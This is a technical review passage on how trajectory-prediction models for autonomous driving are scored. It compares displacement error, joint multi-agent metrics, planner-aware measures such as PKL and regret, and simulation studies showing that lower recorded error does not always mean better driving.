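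A third option is to count the errors that exceed a fixed limit. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, did this for pedestrians at one junction in Aachen, Germany. They forecast 2.4 seconds ahead and counted every case with an ADE above 1 m. They also trained their network with 20% more weight on coordinate errors above 1 m. The last row of the table adds the time to a possible collision with each nearby vehicle and the pedestrian's position relative to crossing areas.

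| Version | ADE | Cases above 1 m, of 59,095 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.210 m | 247 |
| More weight on large errors | 0.190 m | 161 |
| Same, with traffic and crossing information | 0.184 m | 107 |

Both changes lowered the number of large errors by about a third (34.8% for the first and 33.5% for the second), but the first lowered the ADE by 9.5% and the second by only 3.2%. The drop in large errors could hardly have affected the ADE, because the 161 large errors averaged 1.23 m and together contributed about 3 mm to the ADE of 190 mm.

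The counts are less reliable than they look. The researchers made a new forecast every 0.2 seconds as each pedestrian walked, and the test set contained at most about 420 people. Each person therefore supplied about 140 heavily overlapping cases on average, so better forecasts for a few people could explain the drop from 161 to 107.

The number of large errors also depends on whether the limit applies to the average or the final error. The second version's ADE exceeded 1 m in 0.3% of cases, while its final error exceeded 1 m in 6,033 cases, or about 10%. Avineri and colleagues describe 1 m as a practical tolerance, not a boundary between safe and unsafe forecasts. A forecast that puts a pedestrian 1.2 m too far along the pavement throughout counts as a large error, but one that is off by 0.8 m does not, even if it puts the pedestrian at the kerb when they have already stepped into the road.

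## Scoring each road user separately

Most of the scores described so far are computed for each agent separately. They suit marginal forecasts, which give every agent its own set of modes. A joint forecast has modes for the whole scene, each containing one path for every agent. The two kinds of forecast differ when one agent's movement depends on another's, and scoring agents separately does not measure that difference.

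### Two cars at a merge

Suppose cars A and B reach a merge at the same moment. Each is equally likely to go first, and the other then yields. For each car, the predictor has an accurate "go" mode and an accurate "yield" mode, each with a probability of 50%. Whichever car goes first, both cars have a mode that ends in the right place, so the minFDE is zero. The probabilities are also right for each car, so no others would have a better expected score under a proper scoring rule applied to each car separately.

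A planner needs to know what the two cars will do together. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies their probabilities:

| Car A | Car B | Probability if independent | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes | yields | 25% | 50% |
| yields | goes | 25% | 50% |
| goes | goes | 25% | 0% |
| yields | yields | 25% | 0% |

Half the probability falls on outcomes that never occur. A predictor that pairs the modes correctly gives the planner a much better forecast, but both predictors have a minFDE of zero and the same probabilities for each car.

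The ego vehicle faces a similar problem at the junction. Suppose the oncoming car has a 40% chance of turning left, and a pedestrian has a 50% chance of stepping onto the crossing in the side road. If both happen, the car may stop for the pedestrian while still blocking the ego vehicle's lane. The marginal forecasts don't determine the chance of both happening. It is 20% if the two events are independent, zero if the driver turns only when the crossing is clear, and could be as high as 40% if the same green light releases them both.

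### Joint versions of the scores

Let ŷₙₖ(T) be the final position of agent n in mode k, and let the sums run over N agents. Then

marginal minFDE = (1/N) · Σ (the smallest value, over k, of ‖ŷₙₖ(T) − yₙ(T)‖)

joint minFDE = the smallest value, over k, of (1/N) · Σ ‖ŷₙₖ(T) − yₙ(T)‖

*Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) points out that the marginal and joint formulas differ only in the order of averaging and taking the minimum. The marginal score can take car A's position from one mode and car B's from another, while the joint score must use the same mode for both. Joint minADE follows the same rule but also averages the error over the time steps.

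Suppose one car goes at the merge and the other yields, and that going puts a car's endpoint 20 m beyond where yielding would. A predictor whose two joint modes are "both go" and "both yield" has a marginal minFDE of zero, because each car's true endpoint appears in one of the modes. Its joint minFDE is 10 m, because each mode is exact for one car and 20 m off for the other. If the two modes instead had one car going and the other yielding, in either order, the joint minFDE would also be zero.

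Waymo's joint miss rate counts a miss unless a single joint forecast places every agent inside its window. For an agent initially moving faster than 11 m/s, the window at 8 seconds extends 6 m lengthwise and 3 m sideways from the true position. Both limits are halved for agents slower than 1.4 m/s. If a forecast has final errors of 0 m for one agent and 8 m for another, the average error is only 4 m, but the forecast is still a miss because the second agent falls outside its window.

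For the same set of modes, the joint error can never be lower than the marginal error, because the marginal error uses each agent's best mode, even if those modes come from different joint predictions. With K modes each, N agents have K^N combinations. Six modes give 36 combinations for two agents, 7,776 for five and about 60 million for ten. If ten cars were each equally likely to go straight or turn, independently of one another, six joint modes could cover at most six of the 1,024 possible outcomes. Some joint error is therefore unavoidable in a busy scene, even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

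*From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to build joint forecasts from marginal ones. A program multiplies the agents' mode probabilities and keeps the K most probable combinations. To run faster, it adds one agent at a time and discards unlikely combinations after each step.

This method can discard the wrong combinations. Suppose car A goes first 60% of the time and car B 40%. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 36% for "A first", 24% each for "both go" and "both yield", and 16% for "B first". A program that kept the three most likely combinations would drop "B first", which happens 40% of the time, and keep "both go" and "both yield", which never happen.

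### Joint scores for pedestrians

Weng and colleagues rescored seven published models on the five pedestrian scenes that Gupta and colleagues had used for Social GAN. Each model made 20 joint forecasts of the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives average errors for some of the models and for a version of AgentFormer that Weng and colleagues retrained.

| Model | Marginal minADE | Joint minADE |
|---|---|---|
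| Social GAN | 0.528 m | 0.589 m |
| Trajectron++ | 0.316 m | 0.445 m |
| View Vertically | 0.267 m | 0.408 m |
| MemoNet | 0.219 m | 0.428 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 m | 0.384 m |
| AgentFormer, retrained | 0.245 m | 0.357 m |

Weng and colleagues summarise the joint errors as about twice the marginal ones, though the increase in minADE ranges from 12% for Social GAN to 95% for MemoNet. They conclude that marginal scores are too optimistic. Much of the gap probably comes from the number of combinations, since the gap grows with the size of the crowd. In a scene averaging 1.4 pedestrians, AgentFormer's marginal error was 0.451 m and its joint error 0.482 m. In a scene averaging 25.7 pedestrians, the errors were 0.254 m and 0.622 m. MemoNet has the lowest marginal error in the table, but AgentFormer has a lower joint error. This change in ranking is better evidence than the size of the gap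 that the joint score measures something new.

Weng and colleagues retrained AgentFormer after adding the joint error of the closest forecast to its training loss. This lowered the joint minADE by 7% and raised the marginal minADE by 5%. They also counted a collision whenever two predicted pedestrians came within 20 cm of each other. The share of pedestrians in a collision, averaged over all 20 forecasts, fell from 6.3% to 5.4%. In the recordings, it was 0.5%.

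Weng and colleagues see this as evidence that training for joint accuracy also reduces collisions, but their other results are mixed. A second collision rate, for the forecast with the lowest joint error, rose from 14.8% to 15.9%. (Their table is inconsistently labeled, so it is unclear which rate is which.) The same change to View Vertically lowered its joint error but raised both collision rates. A version of AgentFormer trained on joint error without the marginal term had the fewest collisions, at 5.1%, but its joint minADE of 0.386 m was no better than the original's.

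### Waymo and Argoverse

In Waymo's interaction prediction task, a model receives 1 second of history and produces up to six joint forecasts of two agents over the next 8 seconds. In the validation set that Ettinger and colleagues describe, 77.5% of the pairs are two vehicles, 14.9% a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% a vehicle and a cyclist.

For soft mAP, a joint forecast is a hit only if both agents are inside their windows. The scoring program sorts each pair into a bucket by the path of one arbitrarily chosen agent, so a pair in which one car goes straight and the other turns left across its path may count as either "straight" or "left".

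Waymo also reports an overlap rate, which is the share of pairs in which either agent's predicted box ever overlaps the other's or that of any other object visible when the forecast began. Waymo checks only the highest-confidence joint forecast for each pair and ignores the other five. At the merge, "both go" would count as an overlap if the boxes met. "Both yield" never happens, but it wouldn't count as an overlap, so a predictor can get a low overlap rate by forecasting too much caution from everyone. The overlap rate doesn't affect an entry's rank.

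In the multi-agent track of Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues score the main agent and every other agent that stays in view for the full 11 seconds and is within 30 m of the ego vehicle. The track reports joint minADE and minFDE for six modes. For the joint mode closest to the recorded motion, it also reports the share of agents whose predictions miss and the share whose predictions collide.

Konstantinidis and colleagues used this track to compare ways of making joint forecasts. They started each time from the same marginal predictor, SIMPL, so that other design differences would not affect the comparison. One approach recombined SIMPL's marginal modes by probability. Another trained the network on joint error, first with its original output stage and then with a larger one that lets the modes influence one another. The last was a generative model, which draws random numbers and turns each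 draw into one future for the whole scene.

| Approach | Joint minFDE | Agents missed | Agents in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombined marginal modes | 2.46 m | 23.9% | 0.94% |
| Joint training, original output stage | 2.52 m | 26.6% | 0.93% |
| Joint training, linked modes | 2.20 m | 24.5% | 0.85% |
| Generative model with the lowest error | 2.01 m | 24.1% | 1.53% |

Simple recombination did surprisingly well, although it took about 32 milliseconds per scene, twice as long as the jointly trained network with the same design. Many agents in a scene probably don't affect one another, in which case multiplying their probabilities introduces little error.

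The generative model had the lowest joint error but 80% more agents in collisions than the network with linked modes. However, both numbers describe only the closest mode. Konstantinidis and colleagues also looked at all six modes for a scene where one car had to give way. The network with linked modes predicted that both cars would suddenly drive backwards in one mode and stop abruptly in another. None of its modes contained the left turn that one car actually made. In the generative model's forecasts, that car gave way every time and then turned left or drove on. This is a single scene, but it suggests that the linked network's lower collision rate may not hold for the modes the benchmark ignores.

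Newer predictors often make marginal forecasts first and then combine them with a trained network. *SHARP* (2026) compares every agent's modes with those of the other agents before it produces K joint futures. *JAM* (2025) addresses the poor quality of low-probability joint modes. Its network first proposes every type of path for each agent, so that rare manoeuvres are available when it forms the joint forecast. *JAM* outperformed the frameworks it was compared with on Waymo's interaction benchmark.

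### Missing interaction modes

Joint minFDE is a distance, so it doesn't show whether the predictor expected the correct car to go first. Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Mode Collapse Happens*, using pairs of vehicles in nuScenes that start on separate paths and reach a shared stretch of road within 6 seconds of each other. Only 351 of 16,756 pairs qualified, and they tested on the 41 in the validation set.

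For each moment before the cars met, the researchers simulated one car accelerating and the other braking, then the reverse. They kept the cars on their recorded paths and allowed only comfortable accelerations. If either car could go first without a collision, a complete forecast should include both orders. They identified the order in each forecast by which way a line between the two cars rotates as they pass.

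The table compares AgentFormer, which made five joint forecasts, with a constant-velocity forecast and an "oracle". The oracle used each car's true path but not its true speed, and combined simple braking, accelerating and constant-speed profiles to cover as many orders as possible.

| Model | Actual order in some mode | A possible order missing | Joint minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 89.3% | 69.8% | 6.48 m |
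| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 100% | 9.04 m |
| Oracle | 100% | 18.6% | 8.41 m |

The oracle covers the possible orders far better than AgentFormer but has a higher joint minFDE. The comparison is not entirely fair to joint minFDE, which is computed over every vehicle in the validation set, while the other columns cover only the 41 pairs. The oracle's crude speed profiles could increase its error on cars that interact with nobody. Even so, a reader choosing by joint minFDE would pick AgentFormer, which more often leaves out a possible order.

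A missing order is not always dangerous. Hugenholtz and colleagues note that many of the missing orders were unlikely, and that judging the consequences would require a simulation with a planner. The failure is clearer when the missing order is the one that actually happened. At the last moment when both orders were still possible, none of AgentFormer's modes contained the actual order for two of the 41 pairs (4.9%), and its most probable mode had the wrong order for four.

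### Whether the pairing affects the planner

Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, tested whether a planner would choose differently if a forecast lost its pairings but kept everything that marginal scores measure. The predictor was a small network trained on Argoverse 2. Each of its six joint modes paired a path for the ego vehicle with a future for all the surrounding traffic. One mode assumed constant velocity, and the network learned the other five. Wang then made a second forecast by combining each of the five learned ego paths with each of the five learned traffic futures and multiplying their probabilities. Every agent kept the same paths and probabilities, so the marginal scores did not change.

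The planner considered about 15 possible paths per scene. For each one, it gave more weight to joint modes whose ego path was close to it, in proportion to

p · exp(−d/τ)

where p is the mode's probability, d is the average distance between the two paths, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls. If τ is 4 m, an extra 4 m of distance cuts a mode's weight to 37%. If τ is 1 m, it cuts it to about 2%.

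Across 1,400 scenes and 12 training runs, breaking the pairings changed 3.0% of the planner's choices when τ was 4 m and 8.1% when τ was 1 m. In one case, the planner chose to accelerate at 2 m/s² with the original forecast and at 1 m/s² without the pairings.

The changed choices were not clearly worse. When Wang compared the chosen paths with the recorded traffic, the difference at 4 m was too small to distinguish from chance. At 1 m, the average results favoured the forecast without the pairings. Breaking the pairings makes the planner spread its weight over more traffic futures, and most of that advantage disappeared when Wang made the spread about equal. The test may understate the value of correct pairings, because the predictor's joint modes were very similar and the recorded traffic could not respond to the planner's choice. The experiment therefore shows that marginal scores miss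 something that affects decisions, but it does not show that better pairings make those decisions safer.

Joint scores would have detected the change in Wang's forecasts only if they had included the ego vehicle as an agent. Like the marginal scores, joint minFDE and miss rate use only the best of K modes. A predictor with "A first" and "B first" among its six modes gets a perfect joint minFDE at the merge, even if the other four modes are collisions and have nearly all the probability.

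Joint scores also don't measure how an agent would respond if the ego vehicle acted differently. Suppose the ego vehicle is car A, and car B yielded in every recording where A went first. A may have gone only because B was already slowing down. A joint forecast that pairs "A goes" with "B yields" matches all these recordings, but a planner that relies on it may pull out in front of a car that won't yield.

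## Errors of the same size with different consequences for planning

Joint scores, like other displacement scores, give a metre of error the same weight wherever it occurs, although its effect on driving depends on how it changes the ego vehicle's plan.

Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car are about to pass each other in neighbouring lanes. Both cars are 1.8 m wide and the lanes are 3.84 m wide, so if both stay centred in their lanes, they pass 3.84 − 1.8 = 2.04 m apart. The planner slows the ego vehicle whenever the predicted gap is less than 1 m. The three forecasts in the table are each off to one side by 1.5 m at every time step, so each has an ADE and an FDE of 1.5 m.

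| Forecast position | Recorded position | Expected gap | Actual gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m towards the ego vehicle's lane | middle of its lane | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | unneeded braking |
| 1.5 m away from the ego vehicle's lane | middle of its lane | 3.54 m | 2.04 m | no change |
| middle of its lane | 1.5 m towards the ego vehicle's lane | 2.04 m | 0.54 m | missed hazard |

The second and third forecasts both put the car too far from the ego vehicle, but one is harmless and the other lets the ego vehicle pass at full speed with half a metre of clearance. A score that only distinguished errors towards the ego vehicle from errors away from it would therefore treat the two forecasts as the same kind of error.

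The same scene could also contain ten pedestrians on a path behind a concrete barrier. Their forecasts could be wrong by 1.5 m or 10 m without changing the plan. But if a new predictor reduces each pedestrian's error by 0.5 m and leaves the car's error unchanged, the average error over the eleven agents falls by about 0.45 m.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) isolated this effect in a small artificial world, where a program on an 8 × 8 grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the task. The researchers tested 55 prediction models, most of them made by adding random noise to a perfect model, with the same planner. Two models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the one whose noise fell on the irrelevant numbers and 37% of the time with the other.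 Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with the planner's success rate was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the six relevant numbers.

The relevant numbers also depended on the task. In a second task, a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two goals was correct, and the ranking of the models reversed. Wang and colleagues knew which numbers mattered because they had built the world. When they tried to estimate this from a learned model, they reported a negative result. Nobody has a list of the relevant numbers for a real street, so planning-aware scoring needs another way to identify which errors matter.

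### Comparing two plans

One way is to run the planner twice, once with the true scene and once with the system's version of it, and compare the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, did this to grade object detectors. They trained a neural planner on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. For each moment in the next few seconds, it gives every 0.3 m cell of a grid a probability that the ego vehicle will be there. Let Pₜ be these probabilities when the planner receives the true objects, and Qₜ when it receives the detected ones. The planner KL-divergence (PKL) is

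PKL = Σ D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ), with the sum running over future moments t

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)), with the sum running over cells x

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the plan based on the true scene and the plan based on the detected scene is zero if the two plans are identical. Suppose the planner assigns probabilities to only two cells for the ego vehicle's future position, "further along the road" and "stopped", and gives them 90% and 10% in the true scene. If a falsely detected car in front reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76. If a false detection behind the ego vehicle changes them to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002.

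Philion and colleagues found that a leading detector's worst error was a false object directly in front of the ego vehicle, which made the planner expect to stop. When they deleted true objects one at a time, deleting the closest object did not always change the plan most. In a survey with 730 responses, people's judgments of which errors were more dangerous matched PKL 79% of the time when PKL and nuScenes' own detection score differed.

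*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compares PKL with average precision, a standard measure of detection. The two agree overall but differ at junctions, in dense traffic and at high speed. For one detector, average precision was 0.49 when the ego vehicle was stationary and 0.51 when it was moving very slowly, while PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. Presumably the plan for a stationary vehicle is to keep waiting, whatever errors the detector makes. The comparison also revealed a weakness in the planner, which is not given a route and so may lack the information to choose between turning left and right at a junction.

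The same method could grade a predictor by using forecast paths in one run and recorded paths in the other. However, a larger change in plan can do less harm than a smaller one. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) compare a falsely detected traffic cone that causes a long but safe detour with an error that shifts the path only slightly but makes the vehicle hit something.

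They therefore compare how strongly the planner prefers its best action. Let U(s, a) be the value the planner gives to action a in scene s, and let a* be the best action in the true scene. The preference for a* over another action a is

ξ = E[U(s, a*)] − E[U(s, a)]

where E is the average over the scenes the planner considers possible. Li and Yang compute ξ with the true scene and with the perceived one. Their score is the largest drop in ξ over all the alternatives.

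In their example, a vehicle 2 m wide drives down the middle of a road, with a cone 2 to 3 m to its left. Driving on has a value of 0 if the vehicle misses the cone and −10 if it hits it, and an emergency stop has a value of −5. With the cone in its true position, ξ is 0 − (−5) = 5, so the vehicle drives on. If perception places the cone 2 m too far to the right, in the vehicle's path, ξ falls to −10 − (−5) = −5, and the vehicle stops unnecessarily. By the same calculation, if perception places the cone 5 m too far to the right, on the other side of the vehicle, ξ stays at 5, so this larger error doesn't change the vehicle's decision.

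### When the planner hides the error

These scores all depend on the planner. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that a score may get worse because of the planner, and that a better planner might have handled the same prediction errors. A ranking of predictors obtained with one planner may not hold for another. Planners also need forecasts in particular formats, which can favour predictors that produce them.

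A weak planner can also make a dangerous error look minor. Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the scene ahead of a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s. One version of the planner, tuned for comfort, limits braking to 4 m/s² and needs about 30 m to stop. With this version, the score was worst when the missing obstacle was 30 m away and milder at 20 m and 25 m, because at those shorter distances the vehicle would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. Li and Yang present this as a strength, since the score shows which detections could have prevented a crash. But an engineer using the score to find dangerous perception errors would overlook some of the closest obstacles because the planner brakes too gently.

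Similarly, if an overcautious planner stops for every oncoming car at a junction, a predictor that never forecasts a left turn gets a perfect score.

Li and Yang recommend verifying the planner thoroughly first and comparing only scores obtained with the same planner. This avoids false comparisons, but it doesn't help someone with a different planner choose a predictor. A benchmark could score each predictor with several planners and check whether their ranking stays the same, as some simulation experiments have done. For a company that has already chosen its planner, the scores' dependence on the planner may be an advantage, because errors that this planner can tolerate matter less.

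### A fixed set of manoeuvres

Another reply is to replace the planner with something simpler that doesn't belong to any one system. Shridhar, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Beelines*, working at Uber's self-driving division, used a fixed set of paths for the ego vehicle. Each path has a constant acceleration and a constant heading relative to the road. A forecast "protects" a real object if it would make the ego vehicle stop before reaching that object. For each position along each path, let

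- r be the probability that the ego vehicle gets there,
- u be the probability that no forecast has blocked the path by then,
- o be 1 if a real object occupies the position, and 0 otherwise,
- e be 1 if no real object blocks the path earlier, and 0 otherwise.

The scores for safety and comfort, added up over all paths and positions, are

risk = Σ r · u · o · e / Σ r · e

discomfort = Σ r · (1 − u) · (1 − o) · e / Σ r · (1 − o) · e

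Risk is the share of reachable space that contains an object the forecasts missed. Discomfort is the share of free space that the forecasts needlessly block. For example, a path might have three equally likely positions. If a real car is at the second and no forecast covers it, the ego vehicle can reach two positions and one is dangerous, so the risk is 1/2. If a forecast covers the second position but the real car is at the third, the risk is zero, but the discomfort is 1/2 because the forecast blocks one of the two free positions. A pedestrian behind a barrier is not on any plausible path, and so affects neither score.

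Shridhar and colleagues tested the risk score on 99 difficult scenes that their cars had recorded. They deliberately shortened a predictor's forecasts and simulated the whole driving system with it. Eighteen scenes ended unsafely, involving 27 pedestrians or cyclists. They then ranked the agents in each scene by risk and by distance error 3 seconds ahead:

| Rank of the endangered agent in its scene | By risk | By distance error |
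|---|---|---|
| First | 15 of 27 | 2 of 27 |
| In the top three | 24 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| In the top five | 26 of 27 | 18 of 27 |

One pedestrian stepped into the street although the forecast was that they would stay near the pavement. Among all pedestrians and cyclists, this case ranked 9th by risk but only 120th by distance error, because the kerb and the road are close together. A cyclist who left the road ranked 3rd by distance error but 108th by risk.

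This is good evidence that the score detects one kind of dangerous error, forecasts that are too short, but it doesn't show how well the score would rank two ordinary predictors. Shridhar and colleagues left the comfort score for future work, so it is also unclear how well that score identifies unnecessary braking. The fixed paths include accelerations only up to 3 m/s² and headings only within 15° of the road, so an agent that matters only if the ego vehicle swerves hard will barely affect the score.

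### Weighting each agent's error

Ivanovic and Pavone wanted to keep ordinary displacement errors but weight the agents that matter more heavily. They used a cost function, a formula for how undesirable a path is, instead of a planner. It adds up terms for leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, and coming close to other agents. Inverse optimal control sets the weights of these terms so that paths recorded from human drivers have nearly the lowest possible cost. Different planners can minimise the same cost function.

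The next step is to compute how fast the cost changes when the forecast position of agent n moves slightly. This rate is the sensitivity, gₙ. The planning-informed error for N agents is

(1/N) · Σ f(gₙ) · errorₙ

where f turns a sensitivity into a weight and errorₙ may be ADE, FDE or another score. In a simulated head-on encounter, Ivanovic and Pavone compared two forecasts with the same ADE, one veering into the ego vehicle's path and one steering away from it. The sensitivities were 0.90 and 0.21, and for the agent's true path it was 0.57. They used the weight

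f = 1 + max(0, g of the forecast − g of the true path)

which is 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. The false alarm therefore gets a score a third higher than the other forecast, although both are equally far from the truth.

This weight adds no extra penalty for the opposite error, a missed hazard. If the agent had veered into the ego vehicle's path and the predictor had forecast that it would steer away, the difference would be 0.21 − 0.90, which is negative, so the weight would be 1. Using the absolute difference would raise the weight to 1.69.

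Sensitivity is also a local measure, which can mislead. The penalty for closeness is a bell-shaped function of distance, so its slope is steepest at a moderate distance and zero at the centre. An agent forecast to end up exactly where the ego vehicle will be would therefore add almost nothing to the sensitivity, though moving it a metre could matter a great deal.

On nuScenes, the agents closest to the ego vehicle, such as pedestrians on the pavement, usually had little influence on its plan, so distance alone doesn't reliably show how important an agent is. The predictor Trajectron++ made its most accurate single forecasts for the vehicles that influenced the plan most. Ivanovic and Pavone did not test whether a predictor with a lower weighted error leads to better driving.

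McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, did test the driving, and they used weights in training instead of scoring. Their method runs the actual planner π, but it doesn't need gradients, which many real planners can't provide. First it gives the planner every agent's recorded path, y. Then it replaces the path of agent n with one drawn from the predictor and runs the planner again. After K draws, the weight of the agent is the largest change in the planner's commands:

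wₙ = max over k of ‖π(y) − π(y with agent n's path replaced by draw k)‖

Training maximises Σ wₙ · log q(yₙ), where q(yₙ) is the probability density the predictor assigned to the recorded path. The weight wₙ is large when the forecast causes unneeded braking, and also when the recorded path requires braking but the forecast doesn't. It is zero for a pedestrian behind a barrier.

The test took place in the driving simulator CARLA. A car had to drive 200 m along a street where pedestrians occasionally crossed, and it did so 100 times with each predictor.

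| Predictor | Successful drives | Collisions | Average speed | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89% | 11 | 9.97 m/s | 2.09 m |
| Weighted by planner sensitivity | 94% | 4 | 9.53 m/s | 1.98 m |
| Weighted by change in commands | 99% | 1 | 9.46 m/s | 2.14 m |
| Draws from the simulator's own pedestrian model | 98% | 2 | 10.54 m/s | 1.58 m |

Weighting by the change in commands reduced collisions from 11 to 1, although the ADE was 5 cm worse. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between 1 and 4 collisions could be. The car also drove about 5% more slowly, which may explain a little of the improvement. McAllister and colleagues also tried weights that need no planner, taken from a network that had learned to imitate one. These reduced collisions only from 11 to 9, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. All of these results come from one type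 of scene and one simple planner, which also supplied the successful weights.

### Weighting by scene

A more recent proposal changes the score according to how critical the whole scene is. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue that accuracy matters most on a quiet highway, whereas at a busy junction the planner needs to see every plausible manoeuvre. They trained a network to estimate the probability c that a scene is critical, and combined two measures:

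score = c · D − (1 − c) · ADE

D is the spread of the forecast positions, measured as an area. At a junction where the oncoming car may turn left, c should be high, and a predictor that outputs both the left turn and the straight path scores better than one that outputs only the straight path.

Da and colleagues ran three predictors with one planner in 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes. For each predictor, they correlated its score in each scenario with a combined measure of safety, comfort and efficiency. The correlation was 0.18 to 0.27 for the new score and −0.34 to −0.40 for ADE, with ADE's sign reversed so that higher is better. Larger ADE was therefore associated with better driving.

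These correlations don't show that a less accurate predictor drives better, because each compares different scenes with the same predictor. Larger errors also went with greater efficiency, probably because everyone drives faster on open roads, which increases both displacement error and progress. Choosing a predictor requires comparing different predictors in the same scenes. D is also flawed because doubling the spread of the forecasts in both directions quadruples it, even if no car would go to the added positions.

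### Regret

Regret measures how much better the ego vehicle could have done if it had known what the others would do. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, use it to find the scenes in which a bad forecast led to a bad decision. If R(a) is the planner's reward for action a, calculated with the other agents' recorded behaviour, then

regret = (the largest R(a) over all actions) − R(the action taken)

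In the earlier example, slowing down has a cost of 1, and keeping speed has a cost of 10 if the oncoming car turns left. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and the car turns, the regret is 10 − 1 = 9. If the ego vehicle slows down and the car goes straight, the regret is 1. If a wrong forecast doesn't change the best action, the regret is zero.

Rewards from different situations may not be comparable. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, the ego vehicle forecast that a stopped truck would drive off, changed lanes and collided. In another, it swerved sharply at a junction to avoid traffic. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, although the first decision was clearly worse. The researchers therefore convert rewards to probabilities,

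P(a) = exp(R(a)) / Σ exp(R(b)), with the sum running over all actions b

and subtract the probability of the action taken from the highest probability. This generalised regret was 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve. It also works for planners that choose paths by probability and have no reward function.

The conversion caps generalised regret at 1, and the missed turn in the junction example already scores 0.9998. If the collision penalty were 1,000 units instead of 10, the score would hardly change, so the measure barely distinguishes a serious crash from a minor one.

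High regret can also follow a good forecast. If 5% of such cars turn and the predictor assigns turning a 5% probability, keeping speed is the right decision under those penalties, but one encounter in twenty still ends with a regret of 9.

Nakamura and colleagues simulated 96 scenarios of 20 seconds each, using AgentFormer to forecast the other vehicles. Only 35% of the 20 scenarios with the highest ADE were also among the 20 with the highest regret. In one scenario with high ADE but low regret, most of the error came from a distant vehicle that AgentFormer repeatedly predicted would change lanes.

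They then set aside 20 scenarios for testing and trained AgentFormer further on different selections from the other 76. The table gives the results for the three test scenarios with high regret. Collision cost is the total penalty for contact with other vehicles.

| Extra training data | ADE | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 10.83 |
| 20 scenarios with the lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.49 |
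| 20 random scenarios | 0.366 | 7.21 |
| 20 scenarios with the highest regret | 0.333 | 3.76 |
| All 76 scenarios | 0.326 | 1.18 |

Training on the 20 high-regret scenarios cut the collision cost by 65%, about twice the reduction from 20 random ones. The five versions rank in the same order by ADE as by collision cost, although in the last step ADE fell only from 0.333 to 0.326 while collision cost fell by more than two thirds. The two orders differed in the 17 low-regret test scenarios, where the version without extra training had by far the highest ADE but the second-lowest collision cost. The matching order comes from only three scenarios, but it suggests that ADE may be a better guide to driving when researchers calculate it only for scenes where the forecast affects the plan.

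## Whether lower errors give better driving in simulation

Researchers can test whether predictors with lower ADE lead to better driving by pairing several predictors with the same planner, running each pair in simulation, and comparing how well each pair drives with its predictor's error. The results so far are mixed, partly because driving also depends on the planner, computing time and how the simulated traffic behaves.

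### Why a recording can't settle the question

Suppose an oncoming car has slowed down in the junction, and its driver will turn left if the ego vehicle leaves enough room. If predictor A forecasts that the car will turn now, the planner slows the ego vehicle and the driver takes the gap. If predictor B forecasts that the car will wait, the planner maintains the ego vehicle's speed and the driver waits. Each forecast comes true when the planner acts on it, but a recording contains only one outcome. If the recorded car turned, A has an error near zero and B has an error of many metres.

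Acting on a forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If the predictor forecasts that a car will cut in and the planner closes the gap, that car's driver may stay in lane, and the forecast then looks wrong even though it was correct when it was made.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the dynamics gap. The ego vehicle's motion is fixed in a recording, but on the road it depends on the predictor and influences what the other agents do next, which determines whether later forecasts are right. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares driving among replayed traffic to stepping into a video, where the other cars move but are "completely indifferent to your actions".

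### Eight predictors in reactive traffic

Tran and colleagues measured the gap in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded traffic on real road maps, where other agents react to the ego vehicle. They tested eight predictors, ranging from a constant-velocity model to HiVT and LaneGCN, two neural networks that use the map. They ran each predictor in 50 scenarios per experiment, with the ego vehicle following a 50-metre path among randomly placed vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The planner chose only the speed, and a separate program steered.

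They used two planners. RVO is a simple one that picks a speed to avoid the forecast paths and starts afresh at every time step. DESPOT searches through many possible futures and allows for uncertainty and other agents' reactions.

The driving score is the average of safety, speed and smoothness, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Safety is measured by how much time the ego vehicle spends within 1 m of another agent, because DESPOT rarely caused collisions. A faster or smoother drive can therefore offset close passes in the score.

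The recordings also came from SUMMIT, so a difference between real and simulated traffic can't explain a mismatch between ADE and driving. ADE on these recordings had no significant relation to the driving score with either planner, and with DESPOT the less accurate predictors tended to produce better driving. When ADE was measured during the drives, lower errors went with better driving for both planners. Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0% of the disparity between recorded ADE and driving to the dynamics gap with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT.

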